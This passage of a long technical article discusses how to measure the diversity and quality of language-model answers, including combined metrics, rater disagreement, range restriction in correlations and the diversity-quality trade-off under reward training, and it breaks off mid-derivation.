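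The models in that study date from 2024, and its task, listing uses for a fork, is not much like the requests in Infinity-Chat. Davey, Adelöw and colleagues came closer to the original experiment in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026). They took 390 open-ended prompts in 13 languages from OpenAssistant2, a collection of conversations in which volunteers wrote the replies, and kept only prompts with at least three human replies. They had 23 models with publicly available weights answer each prompt 50 times, and used the same embedding model as Jiang and colleagues.

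Two answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.857, compared with 0.750 for two different models and 0.657 for two different people. Of the 253 pairs of models, 245 were more alike than people were. The eight exceptions all involved one of two very small models that often wrote gibberish in languages other than English, which made their answers look diverse.

Which figures to compare depends on the question. Davey and colleagues defend comparing one model with many people, because someone who used to hear from many people may now consult the same model every time. That gap is 0.200. Comparing different models with different people shows whether switching models brings as much variety as asking another person. That gap is 0.093, less than half as large, so switching models helps, but not as much as asking another person.

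The smaller gap, for answers from different models, is also less certain. The models' answers were about four times as long as the people's, and longer answers may overlap more because each covers more of the topic. Davey and colleagues checked this for answers from the same model by cutting every text to 500 characters, and the gap barely changed. They also found that gap with two other embedding models and with a measure that compares short strings of letters. They ran none of these checks on the comparison between different models.

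The result of that comparison also varied by language. In Basque, the models' answers were less alike than people's. In general, the better a model translated into a language, the more alike its answers in that language were, relative to people's. In languages that models handle badly, part of the variety may come from poor command of the language, and that variety doesn't help anyone who wants a choice of good answers.

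The study still doesn't settle the argument about ideas, because the team measured how similar the texts were without labeling what they said. Some of the gap could come from style, which varies from person to person but is similarly helpful and well organized across many chatbots. Separating style from ideas would take human and model answers of similar length to the same questions, with someone labeling the ideas in both.

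## What makes an answer good when there is no answer key

Measures of diversity cannot exclude nonsense, so evaluators also need a measure of quality. Quality means matching the answer key for the question about sulfur atoms, but people use "quality" to mean at least five different things when they judge a poem or a book recommendation.

| Notion of quality | What it measures | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
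| Minimum standard | Whether an answer is on topic, accurate and does what the user asked | All differences among the answers that pass |
| Average human rating | How much a panel of people like the answer overall | Whether the panel agrees |
| Person-relative quality | How good the answer is for a particular person or group | How well it would serve anyone else |
| Reward model's score | How strongly annotators would prefer the answer, as a model predicts it | Who the annotators were, and what else the model responds to |
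| Rubric grade | How well the answer meets written criteria for the task | Whatever the criteria leave out |

### Where each notion misleads

A minimum standard is misleading when people treat it as the only measure of quality. "Time is a river" is on topic and is a metaphor, so it passes as easily as a striking metaphor would. But leaving out the standard is misleading too. Jiang and colleagues had people compare two Google ads for a mobile car-detailing business, written for a user who wanted two sentences of at most 30 characters each. Every line of both ads was too long, and the shortest had 33 characters. Raters could prefer either ad or call them similar, but they could not say that both had failed.

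An average rating can make very different answers look the same. Suppose 25 people rate two jokes from 1 to 5. Everyone gives the first joke a 3. Twelve people give the second a 5, twelve give it a 1, and one gives it a 3. Both jokes average 3.0, even though nearly half the raters gave the second one the top score.

Person-relative quality would show that difference, but it misleads when people misjudge what is good for them. A student may prefer a finished essay to comments on a draft, even if the comments would teach them more. It is also hard to measure, because the person rating an answer is often not the one who asked for it. The raters in the Infinity-Chat study judged how well each answer achieved "the user's goal", so their ratings mix their own taste with guesses about the user's taste.

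A reward model's score can depend on things that have little to do with quality. *One Bias After Another* (2026) compared reward scores with how closely each text matched the style of particular language models. For the style of two Llama 2 models, the correlations ranged from about −0.2 with one reward model to about 0.15 with another. These correlations are weak, but they suggest that switching reward models could change an answer's rank because of whose style it resembles.

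A rubric at least makes the standard explicit, and it can differ by task. Jain and colleagues argue that quality, like diversity, needs a separate definition for each type of task. But a criterion may not measure what its name suggests. One rubric that Jiang and colleagues gave to AI judges defined "honesty" as whether the response accurately reflected the user's request, so a dishonest answer could easily score well on it.

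*HindSight* (2026) compared an AI judge's grades for research ideas with the research that people later did. Ideas that the judge graded as more novel tended to be less likely to match later work (rank correlation −0.29). The paper attributes this to the judge rewarding ideas that merely sounded novel. Few researchers may also pursue truly novel ideas, which would make matching later work a poor test of novelty.

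### "Good enough" and "best" are different targets

Suppose a panel rates three metaphors about time 4.3, 4.2 and 4.1 out of 5 on average, and a string of random words 1.2. A system that aims for the best answer always returns the first metaphor, while one that aims for any answer above 4 can vary its answers among all three.

The order of the top three may not mean much. If individual ratings of an answer have a standard deviation of 1, the average of 25 ratings has a standard error of 0.2. If two answers' true averages differ by 0.1, a panel of 25 would rank them in the wrong order about 36% of the time. A system that always returns the top-rated answer would then discard the second over a difference that is largely due to chance.

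Aiming for "good enough" has its own difficulty, because where we draw the line can change which single book to recommend. All 100 train travelers rated the bestseller 6, while 40 rated the thriller 9 and the other 60 rated it 2. If a 6 is good enough, the bestseller satisfies all 100 travelers and the thriller satisfies 40. If it takes an 8, the thriller still satisfies 40, but the bestseller satisfies nobody.

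The best target also depends on how much a further improvement is worth. A company choosing a slogan for a national campaign has good reason to keep looking after it finds an acceptable one, but someone naming a minor character in a story does not. Some requests need both targets. For the earlier request about chronic pain, an answer must first meet a strict minimum for drug safety and then aim for the best treatment for the patient.

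### The Infinity-Chat ratings

Jiang's team wanted to know whether automatic scores reflect that several answers can be equally good. They took 50 questions from Infinity-Chat, sorted the models' answers to each into 15 clusters, and drew one answer from each cluster. Twenty-five people rated each of the 750 answers from 1 to 5, for a total of 18,750 ratings. The team also formed ten pairs of answers per question and had 25 people compare each pair, for another 12,500 judgments. The 2,296 raters all spoke English as their first language, and about 85% were American, British or Canadian.

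The team set these judgments against three kinds of automatic score. Six reward models each gave every answer a number. Four AI judges (GPT-4o and a smaller model called Prometheus, each with two different rubrics) graded the answers from 1 to 5. For 56 language models, the team used perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σᵢ ln p(xᵢ))

Here N is the number of tokens in the answer, and p(xᵢ) is the probability the model assigns to each token based on the tokens before it. The team counted low perplexity as a sign of quality, though it shows only that the text is predictable.

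The next table gives the rank correlation between each kind of score and the human judgments. The first two columns of figures are for single answers and the last two for pairs.

| Score | All 750 answers | 598 answers with similar ratings | All 500 pairs | 300 pairs with the most "similar" votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models (average of 56) | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| Reward models (average of 6) | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
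| GPT-4o as an overall judge | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.18 |

Even on the full sets, no kind of score closely matched human judgments. On single answers, the reward models' agreement with people ranged from 0.08 to 0.46, although the team had chosen models that ranked high on a standard benchmark. On pairs, predictability alone matched human judgments about twice as well as the average reward model did, perhaps because raters tend to like familiar-sounding text.

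The models' scores also agreed less with human ratings when people disagreed with one another. For the 120 answers with the most varied ratings, as measured by Shannon entropy, the correlation was 0.17 for language models and 0.29 for both reward models and AI judges. For the 30 most disputed answers, it was −0.11 for language models, −0.07 for reward models and 0.07 for AI judges. For the 325 most disputed pairs, GPT-4o's correlation was 0.03.

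Jiang and colleagues conclude that automatic scores are less well calibrated to human judgment when answers are similarly good or when people's tastes differ. They attribute this to the assumption that everyone shares one notion of quality.

### What a narrower range does to a correlation

A simpler explanation for much of the fall is that choosing answers with similar ratings lowers the correlation, even if the automatic scores are exactly as accurate as before. A bathroom scale that is accurate to within a kilogram will rank a crowd of adults almost perfectly by weight. The same scale will get the order wrong much more often among wrestlers in a single weight class, because the differences between their weights are smaller.

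Statisticians call this range restriction and have a formula for its size. If the full set has a correlation of *r*, and the selection shrinks the standard deviation of the human ratings to a fraction *u* of what it was, the expected correlation is

r′ = u·r / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

Jiang and colleagues selected the 598 answers by removing those with unusually high or low ratings. They dropped any answer whose average rating was more than half an interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the ratings) above or below that middle half. The rule kept 80% of the answers. If average ratings follow a bell curve, it would keep 82% and shrink the standard deviation to 69% of its original value.

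| Score | Full set | Expected from the narrower range alone | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Reward models | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o as an overall judge | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.28 |

The narrower range could therefore explain all of the fall for the language models and most of the fall for the others. This calculation is rough because the formula assumes a straight-line relationship and the real ratings may not follow a bell curve.

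The team reports no correction for range, but one of its robustness checks is relevant. When the team chose the 40% of answers with the most similar ratings across all questions, the correlations fell to 0.15 for language models, 0.10 for reward models and 0.12 for AI judges. When it chose the most similarly rated answers within each question, they were 0.34, 0.30 and 0.23. If the team pooled the questions to calculate the correlation, the second method would have kept more of the overall range, because some questions attract better answers. The paper describes its findings as consistent across selection methods, but only the AI judges' correlation fell much with the second method. *HindSight* gives a similar explanation for its weak results with a baseline system, whose ideas probably varied less in quality.

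The results on disagreement have a related problem. For pairs, the team measured disagreement as

1 − (max(C₁, C₂) + ½C_tie) / C_total

where C₁ and C₂ are the numbers of raters who preferred each answer, C_tie is the number who called them similar, and C_total is the total. Because the three counts add up to the total, this simplifies to

½ − |C₁ − C₂| / (2C_total)

The measure therefore depends only on the margin between the two answers. If all 25 raters call a pair similar, the pair gets 0.5, the highest possible disagreement score, even though everyone agreed. Choosing the most "disputed" pairs means choosing those with the narrowest margins, which restricts the range again.

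For single answers, the result depends on how one measures disagreement. On the 30 answers with the largest share of raters outside the majority, the reward models' correlation rose to 0.38 instead of falling below zero. With so few answers, chance can move a correlation by about 0.35 in either direction.

These correlations cannot show whether automatic scores handle equally good answers well. A reward model could give equally good answers almost identical scores, as the team wants, and still have zero correlation with the tiny remaining differences in human ratings. A better test would compare the gaps between a reward model's scores for answers that people rate alike with the gaps between its scores for answers in general. It would also help to split the 25 raters into two groups and see how well one group's average ratings predict the other's, because no automatic score can be expected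 to do much better than that.

### Is disagreement error or information?

The 25 people who rate a poem may give different ratings because their tastes differ or because some of them were not paying attention. *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) uses "human label variation" to mean plausible differences between people's labels, as distinct from errors such as slips of attention. Plank prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all be right. For example, when someone asks "Everything ok?" and a friend replies "I'm just mad at my agent", readers can reasonably differ over whether the reply means yes.

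Developers usually remove such differences by taking a majority vote or discarding the disputed items. Under a majority vote, a 13 to 12 split produces the same label as a 25 to 0 one. Plank urges researchers to publish every individual label and to train and test models on the full distribution of labels, an approach others call perspectivism. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) goes further and treats preserving differing judgments as a goal in itself (the meaning of "Selbstzweck"). It cites an analysis of two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which raters disagreed on more than 30% of examples and pure error explained fewer than a quarter of those disagreements.

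If three-quarters of disagreements are not pure error, a majority vote discards a lot of useful information. But keeping every label would also preserve the careless ones, so someone has to judge which labels are plausible. Plank calls separating errors from real variation an open challenge. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) sensibly does not assume in advance that differences between labels are errors or that they are real variation.

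One way to tell mistakes from real disagreement is to ask people for their reasons and let them reconsider. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators read 500 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. They explained each label in one sentence, producing 1,933 labels with explanations. Two months later, the same people judged whether each label and explanation made sense, without knowing who had written it. If annotators reject their own earlier label, it was probably a mistake, but if two annotators each still accept their own differing labels, the disagreement is more likely to be real.

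*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) analyzed these labels under two definitions of error. The first counted a label as an error if it differed from the consensus. By that definition, error depended mainly on the item, and the odds of an error were about nine times as high for ambiguous items. The second counted a label as an error only if the annotator who gave it later rejected it. By that definition, error rates varied widely between annotators but hardly at all between items, and people were somewhat less likely to reject their own labels on ambiguous items. So annotators often differed from the consensus on ambiguous sentences and still stood by their labels, as one would expect if the variation was real. The evidence is limited, because there were only four annotators and the team identified the ambiguous items partly from the labels themselves.

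An annotator can give the same label twice and still be wrong. In an example from Chew and colleagues, an annotator without medical knowledge twice marks as false the true claim that vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of bone fractures. An annotator who changes a label isn't necessarily careless, since the same person could reasonably read "Oh, that's just perfect" as sincere one time and sarcastic the next.

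Another test is to look for patterns across many items. Chew and colleagues propose a statistical model of whether one person accepts another's label, with separate effects for the item, the person who wrote the label, the person judging it, and the pair of people. If most of the variation comes from the items, everyone is probably trying to measure the same thing and finding some cases hard. If certain pairs of people keep accepting each other's labels and rejecting everyone else's, they probably share a point of view. For the goldfish poems, one could check whether the readers who preferred the rhyming poem also prefer rhyme in poems about other animals, a pattern that a careless rater would not show.

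The Infinity-Chat ratings are not well suited to either test. The 2,296 raters averaged about 14 judgments each, too few to reveal most people's tastes, and the study did not ask them to explain a rating or return to it later. Researchers can see from 25 ratings of one answer that people differ, but to find out why, they would need many more ratings from each person, including repeat ratings of some answers.

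## Measures that combine diversity and quality

A system that recommends the same good book three times can score well on average quality, and one that recommends three strings of random words can score well on diversity. *PaDGAN* (2020), a paper on generating engineering designs, explains that choosing for quality alone tends to pick similar good items repeatedly, and that choosing for diversity alone can pick "low-quality outliers". Evaluators therefore need a measure that accounts for both, and researchers have proposed many.

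We can compare these measures using the example of the 100 train travelers. Suppose the system can recommend one of three lists: the bestseller three times; the bestseller, the thriller and the history; or the thriller, the history and the poetry. As before, the average ratings are 6.0 for the bestseller, 4.8 for the thriller, 4.7 for the history and 3.7 for the poetry.

### Weighted sums

The simplest approach, which comes from research on search engines, gives points for quality and takes points away for similarity. Goldstein and Carbonell (1998), in *Summarization*, imagined a reporter looking up airline disasters. The top result and more than 30 results after it are about the crash of TWA flight 800. All of them are relevant, but the reporter may give up before reaching a different crash.

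Their method, maximal marginal relevance, builds the list one document at a time. At each step it adds the document *d* with the highest value of

λ × (similarity of d to the query) − (1 − λ) × (similarity of d to the most similar document already chosen)

λ ranges from 0, where only difference counts, to 1, where only relevance counts. Goldstein and Carbonell suggest surveying a topic with λ around 0.3 and then narrowing the search with λ around 0.7. In their pilot study, five undergraduates tried both a diversified ranking and an ordinary one. Four chose the diversified ranking for a final search, and the fifth liked having similar stories grouped together.

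A useless item can still outscore a useful one by being different. Suppose the system has already recommended the thriller, and the history's similarity to it is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The history's quality is 0.47 on the same scale. A string of random words has a quality of 0 and a similarity of 0. With λ at 0.5, the history scores −0.015 and the random words score 0, so the system recommends the random words. With λ at 0.7, the history scores 0.18 and the random words still score 0. Goldstein and Carbonell reduce this problem by reordering only documents that are already relevant enough. Even so, λ weighs two quantities that have no common unit, and a value that suits news searches may not suit poems.

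The harmonic mean of quality Q and diversity D, 2QD / (Q + D), falls to zero if either of them does, so a high value of one cannot make up for the complete absence of the other. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026), a study of creative text generation, uses this measure but normalizes it separately for each plot, so values from different plots are not comparable.

### Counting the good answers that differ

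An evaluator can avoid exchange rates by setting a minimum standard and counting the different answers that meet it. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, call this effective semantic diversity:

(number of distinct valid answers) / (number of answers drawn)

They tried it mainly on computer programs, because a computer can check both whether a program is valid and whether two programs differ. Each of their 108 tasks described only the input, such as a list of groups of four numbers, and let the model decide what to do with it. A program counted as valid if it ran on every test input without an error and returned something. Two valid programs counted as the same if they gave identical outputs on every test input.

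Models tuned on human preferences were often less diverse than models without that training when the measure ignored quality, but they were more diverse when measured by effective semantic diversity. Their valid programs were more alike, but they wrote so many more valid programs that they still produced more variety overall. To illustrate with invented numbers, an untuned model might write 20 working programs in 100 attempts, all different, while a tuned model writes 80 that do 40 different things, which is more repetitive but gives a user twice as many usable ideas.

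As with the choice of a single book, the result depends heavily on the minimum rating. If a book needs an average rating of at least 3, all four books pass, and both of the varied sets contain three good answers. At 4, the poetry fails, so the set with the bestseller has three good answers and the other has two. At 5, only the bestseller passes, so recommending it three times scores the same as recommending it with the thriller and the history.

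Shypula and colleagues also used a version that compares pairs of answers. Its formula for programs counts a working program and a broken one as different, so replacing working programs with broken ones can raise the score. Ten copies of one working program score 0, but five copies plus five programs that crash score 0.56, because 25 of the 45 pairs count as different. Their formula for stories avoids this by multiplying each pair's difference by the quality of both stories, so a pair with a worthless story adds nothing.

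### Adding up the quality of new answers

A pass mark ignores how far above it an answer is. In NoveltyBench, Zhang and colleagues instead give each new answer credit for its quality, and less credit the later it comes. They assume that after each answer, a user asks for another with probability *p*, which they call patience. For *k* answers, the score is

utility_k = (1 − p) / (1 − pᵏ) × Σᵢ pⁱ⁻¹ × newᵢ × uᵢ

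where uᵢ is the quality of answer *i* from 1 to 10, and newᵢ is 1 if no earlier answer is functionally equivalent to it and 0 otherwise. The fraction at the front keeps the maximum at 10. With patience at 0, the score is just the quality of the first answer. The team set patience at 0.8, so that 64% of users see a third answer and about 13% see a tenth. The quality figures come from a reward model, whose scores the team converted to the ten-point scale by matching them to the spread of GPT-4's grades.

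The three places in the list have weights of 0.41, 0.33 and 0.26. If we use each book's average rating as its quality, a list with the bestseller in all three places scores only 2.46, because the repeats add nothing. A list of the bestseller, thriller and history scores 5.27, and a list of the thriller, history and poetry scores 4.48.

A repeat scores nothing even if it is much better than the original. If a model writes a dull goldfish poem rated 2 and then a poem rated 9 with the same story, the pair scores 1.1, but it would score 5.0 in the opposite order. The assumption about patience is also crude. A traveler who loves the first thriller has little reason to ask for another book, but the formula still assumes an 80% chance that they will.

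Newer models have replaced all 20 models in the benchmark's 2025 results, but the results still show the effect of including quality in the measure.

| Model | Distinct answers in 10 | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Gemma-2-2b | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Gemma-2-27b | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |

Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, gave the most distinct answers of all 20 models, but so many of them were poor that GPT-4o scored higher on utility. Gemma-2-2b, which is nearly as small, had the highest utility. Among the Llama and Gemma models, the larger ones did better when only the first answer counted, but their utility fell faster as patience rose.

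Zhang and colleagues also had eight members of their own team answer 100 of the prompts. They repeatedly asked three models for a different answer, leaving each model's earlier answers in the conversation. All three models roughly matched the variety of the eight people, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro had higher utility than the people did. These models could evidently produce more good answers than they gave by default.

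### Diversity coverage

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, wanted to judge a set of answers whatever order they came in, so they left out patience. Their measure, diversity coverage, is

(total quality of the distinct answers) / (number of answers drawn × top quality)

With 10 as the top quality, giving the bestseller as all three answers scores 0.20. The set of bestseller, thriller and history scores 0.52, and the set of thriller, history and poetry scores 0.44.

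Because this measure adds up quality, many weak answers can outscore a few strong ones. Fifty different answers worth 3 points each score 30%, the same as 15 perfect answers and 35 repeats. Most users would probably prefer the 15 perfect answers. The problem also appears in the results of Liu and colleagues, who drew 50 answers per question and used the same reward model and ten-point scale as NoveltyBench.

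| Model | Distinct answers in 50 | Average quality | Diversity coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B | 42.6 | 3.0 | 23.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.0 | 4.7 | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 24.2 | 5.0 | 20.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.7 | 4.4 | 19.8% |

OLMo-2-1B, a tiny model with about a billion parameters, beat three leading models of early 2026 by producing a large number of mediocre answers.

The percentages are also easy to misread, since a coverage of 23.8% doesn't mean that the model found 23.8% of the good answers. If an open-ended question has only five distinct good answers, even a perfect reply can't score much above 10% when the measure expects 50. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem for questions with a known list of answers, such as the days of the week, by defining coverage as the share of the list that the model names.

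### Choosing a model for each question

Liu and colleagues' main finding is that different models do best on different questions. They asked 18 openly available models, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters, to list as many answers as they could to questions from WildChat. On 30% of the questions, no model beat all the others by at least 5%. The rest had a clear winner, and more than five models each won at least 5% of the questions.

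This suggests sending each question to the model that will handle it best. The team trained a router, a program that chooses the model before any model has answered. For each of the 18 models, a small classifier takes the model's internal representation of the question and estimates the chance that the model would give the best set of answers. The router then sends the question to the model with the highest estimate.

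| Way of choosing a model | Diversity coverage |
|---|---|
| A random model for each question | 18.1% |
| The best single model for every question | 23.8% |
| The trained router | 26.3% |
| The ideal model for each question | 33.0% |

The router closed about a quarter of the gap between the best single model and the ideal choice. It gave fewer distinct answers than the best single model (38.1 instead of 42.6), so the gain came from its higher average quality (3.6 instead of 3.0). It picked the ideal model only 24% of the time. The score for the ideal choice is probably slightly too high, because it comes from picking the winner after seeing the scores, and some winners will have been lucky.

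The gain didn't carry over well to new kinds of question. On NoveltyBench's hand-written prompts, the same router scored 39.3% and the best single model 38.6%, not a significant difference. A version that used one general-purpose representation of the question for all 18 classifiers scored 40.7%. Routing also took two to three times as long as always using the best single model, mostly because that model was small and the router often chose a bigger one.

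### Multiplying quality by diversity

Other measures multiply the two quantities. A determinantal point process is a rule for drawing sets at random that makes sets of similar items unlikely. According to *Learning Determinantal Point Processes* (2012), researchers first used it to model fermions, a class of subatomic particle. When items also differ in quality, the probability of drawing a set S is proportional to

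(product of the squared qualities qᵢ² of its members) × det(K_S)

as *MO-PaDGAN* (2020), another paper on engineering design, writes it. K_S is the table of similarities between the members, and det is its determinant. For two answers with similarity *s*, the determinant is 1 − s², so it is 1 if they have nothing in common and 0 if they are identical. One can picture each answer as an arrow whose length is its quality and whose direction is its content. The score is then the square of the volume that the arrows span, which is large only if they are long and point in different directions.

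If the four books have nothing in common, a set of the bestseller, thriller and history is 2.6 times as likely to be drawn as a set of the thriller, history and poetry. Any set that repeats a book has a probability of zero. Recommending the thriller, the history, the poetry and then the thriller again therefore scores no better than recommending the thriller four times, even though the one extra copy wastes only a moment of the reader's time.

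The Vendi score does not fall to zero when a set contains duplicates. Nguyen and Dieng (2024), in *Quality-Weighted Vendi Scores and Their Application to Diverse Experimental Design*, extended it to take account of quality, for use in searches for new drugs and materials. Their formula is

quality-weighted Vendi score = (average quality) × (Vendi score)

and they interpret the result as the effective number of high-quality items. If the books have nothing in common, the bestseller three times scores 6.0, the set with the bestseller, thriller and history 15.5, and the set with the poetry 13.2.

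This formula can reward nonsense. Ten identical answers, each with a quality of 8, have a Vendi score of 1 and a combined score of 8.0. Replacing one of them with a string of random words with a quality of 0 lowers the average quality to 7.2 but raises the Vendi score to 1.38. The combined score rises by about a quarter, to 9.97, even though the set has lost a good answer. This happens because the formula averages quality over the whole set, so it doesn't distinguish diversity that comes from good answers from diversity that comes from bad ones.

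Multiplying quality by diversity also requires a quality scale with a meaningful zero. *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization* (2025) notes that the average quality must not be negative, because greater diversity would then lower the combined score. Raw reward-model scores have no meaningful zero, since only the differences between them are meaningful. Suppose a varied set has an average reward of 1 and a Vendi score of 3, while a repetitive set has an average reward of 4 and a Vendi score of 1. The repetitive set scores higher, 4 to 3, but adding 10 to every reward would put the varied set ahead, 33 to 14.

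### The chance that each kind of user finds a good answer

A search engine that receives the query "Flash" can't tell whether the user wants the Adobe software, the hero Flash Gordon or a village in Great Britain. Agrawal, Gollapudi and colleagues (2009), in *Diversifying Search Results*, therefore scored a set of results by the probability that the average user finds at least one of them useful:

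P(S) = Σ_c P(c) × (1 − Π_d (1 − V(d, c)))

P(c) is the share of users who mean *c*, and V(d, c) is the probability that result *d* satisfies such a user. The product of 1 − V(d, c) over the set is the probability that every result fails that user. Once the official Adobe page is on the list, another page about the software adds little. So even if 60% of users want the software, pages about it don't get six of the ten places.

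If a book rated 9 has a 90% chance of satisfying a reader, the set of thriller, history and poetry scores 0.938. The set of bestseller, thriller and history scores lower, at 0.920.

Finding the best set is hard when there are many candidates, so Agrawal and colleagues add one result at a time, always choosing the one that raises the score most. They prove that this gives at least about 63% of the best possible score. In the book example, their method picks the bestseller first, then the thriller, then the history. The resulting set scores 0.920 but is not the best one, which leaves out the bestseller.

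The formula also assumes that results fail independently of each other. A set that lists the bestseller three times would score 1 − 0.4³, or 0.936, almost as high as the best set, as if a reader who disliked the book had two more chances to like it. An evaluator can fix this by removing repeats first, which lowers the score to 0.60. But the formula would still overrate a set with two very similar thrillers, though by less.

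A simpler fix is to count only the best answer for each group:

Σ_g w_g × (group g's highest rating for any answer in the set)

where w_g is the group's share of the readers. This is person-relative quality for a whole set, and it equals the average rating when every reader takes the book they like most.

Finding out what users want is the difficult part in practice. Agrawal and colleagues first tested their method with the same estimates of users' intentions that it had used to choose the results, which made the test too easy. They then asked seven paid workers for each of 200 queries to choose the meaning they had in mind and grade the results for that meaning. On more than 70% of the queries, the workers did not all choose the same meaning. On a scale that weights each meaning by how many workers chose it, the method's diversified top five results still scored slightly higher than a commercial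 search engine's top five (0.869 versus 0.860).

### Why the ranking reverses

The measures disagree about which set of books is best.

| Measure | Bestseller three times | Bestseller, thriller, history | Thriller, history, poetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct answers with an average rating of at least 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| NoveltyBench utility | 2.46 | 5.27 | 4.48 |
| Diversity coverage | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
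| Quality-weighted Vendi score | 6.0 | 15.5 | 13.2 |
| Chance of a satisfying answer, without repeats | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Average rating of each reader's favorite | 6.0 | 8.25 | 9.0 |

Replacing the bestseller in the second set with the poetry helps the 25 poetry readers and leaves the others no worse off, because readers can ignore a book they don't want. But the poetry has an average rating of 3.7, compared with 6.0 for the bestseller, so the swap lowers every measure that relies on average ratings.

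The ranking changes only if a measure uses each group's own ratings and also lets readers ignore books they don't want. Calculating NoveltyBench utility for each group and averaging the results would not be enough. The formula only adds up ratings, so the results would again be 5.27 and 4.48, and a thriller reader's score would still drop because of a book of poems they will never open. Scoring each set by its book with the highest average rating would not help either, because that would favor any set that includes the bestseller.

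A developer can't calculate such a measure from average ratings alone, but might be able to from each rater's individual judgments if each person rated enough answers to reveal their tastes. Adding up the quality of the answers is easier to justify when one person will use all of them, such as a teacher who needs ten different exercises for a class.

### Does diversity cost quality?

The trade-off that researchers often describe between diversity and quality can appear in measurements even when nobody is worse off. In the book example, every reader is better off when the system names the thriller, the history and the poetry instead of naming the bestseller three times, but the average rating per recommended book falls from 6.0 to 4.4. On a graph of average quality against diversity, this would look like a steep loss.

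Jain and colleagues argue that the trade-off between diversity and quality may come largely from poor measures of both. They developed task-dependent sampling, in which a model first classifies a request as one of eight types of task. The system then requests several answers, either all at once or one after another, and specifies which kind of difference matters for that type. For a math problem, an ordinary request for variety might ask for answers that "represent diverse values", which makes little sense. With task-dependent sampling, the system specifies that there is one correct answer and requests different strategies for reaching it.

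The team tested this on 344 prompts with five models and drew five answers per prompt for each method. On questions with a single correct answer, higher temperatures and general requests for variety produced about two different answers on average, so at least one was wrong. With task-dependent instructions, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet consistently gave just one answer. On math problems, the task-dependent instructions produced two or three different strategies, while general requests for variety did not produce different strategies.

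They then measured the trade-off between diversity and quality in two ways. When they used vocabulary to measure diversity and a reward model to measure quality, GPT-4o's quality fell sharply as its diversity rose. When they used AI judges that were told what kind of difference mattered, and graded quality with a checklist written for each prompt, its quality hardly fell. Quality also fell only slightly for the other models, though more noticeably for the two open-weight ones, which often misidentified the type of task and so received the wrong instructions.

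The experiment shows that the size of the trade-off depends on the measures, but the trade-off may still be real. The team changed both measures at once, so it is unclear which change mattered more. The checklist grades run only from 1 to 5, with 4 meaning "good" and 5 "very good", and a scale this coarse could hide a real loss in quality. The AI judges also looked for the same kinds of difference that the instructions had asked for.

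Other experiments do find that quality falls as diversity rises. Liu and colleagues compared asking a model for one answer at a time with asking it to list every answer it could think of. For a model chosen at random, listing raised the number of distinct answers in 50 from 13.7 to 27.8 but lowered average quality from 4.9 to 3.7, and quality fell further as the list went on. Part of the drop may be due to length. On another set of questions, listed answers were about a third as long as those given one at a time, and a reward model may give short answers lower scores even if the user only wanted a title.

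Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, found a smaller loss of quality with a very different method. They had four reasoning models think in another language before answering in English. Averaged over 14 languages, the share of distinct answers rose by 5 to 8 percentage points, while quality, which GPT-4o mini graded out of 100, fell by 1 to 2 points. Xu and Zhang reasonably call this drop negligible, but it occurred with all four models and was larger for some languages. When a DeepSeek model thought in Hebrew, its share of distinct answers rose from 38% to 50%, and its quality fell from 96 to 89.

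*Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) compared two versions of Llama-3-8B. The base version, which was not trained to follow instructions, was 3.15 times as diverse as the trained version, but the trained version's quality was 5.95 times as high. Both ratios can mislead. The diversity figure includes groups of answers regardless of their quality, a problem that Shypula and colleagues' measure corrects. The quality figure is a ratio of reward scores, which has no clear meaning if those scores have no natural zero.

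The kind of diversity measured also matters, because the same answers can show a gain in one kind and a loss in another. *Controlling the Diversity-Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which models trained to follow instructions used more varied words than their base versions but expressed less varied meanings. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) argues that no single measure is complete, so it plots 11 measures of diversity against two of quality. It reports that using both a base model and its trained version to write each answer can improve diversity and quality together.

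A system can therefore improve in both quality and diversity, at least if it starts out doing worse than it could. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) found the same with a training method that favors unusual answers among the good ones. Its best version used 35% more different words than the original Llama model and also scored higher on quality. But adjusting how strongly the method favored diversity revealed a smooth trade-off between the two. A developer whose model keeps recommending the same bestseller can probably add variety at first without losing quality, but will have to choose between them later.

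## How training toward a score narrows answers, and what can widen them

Training can concentrate a model's answers on a few of the good ones available, a problem researchers call mode collapse. Part of this problem follows from the arithmetic of reward training and would happen even with a perfect reward model.

### The best possible result of reward training

Developers rarely train a model on the reward alone. They also subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which keeps the text coherent and, they hope, preserves some variety. Suppose that the starting model gives answer *y* with probability π₀(y), that the trained model gives it with probability π(y), and that its reward is r(y). The aim is to maximize

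J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y) / π₀(y))

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the KL divergence, which is zero if the two models behave identically and grows as their behavior differs more. β sets the weight of this penalty.

To find the maximum, define a new distribution

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y) / β) / Z

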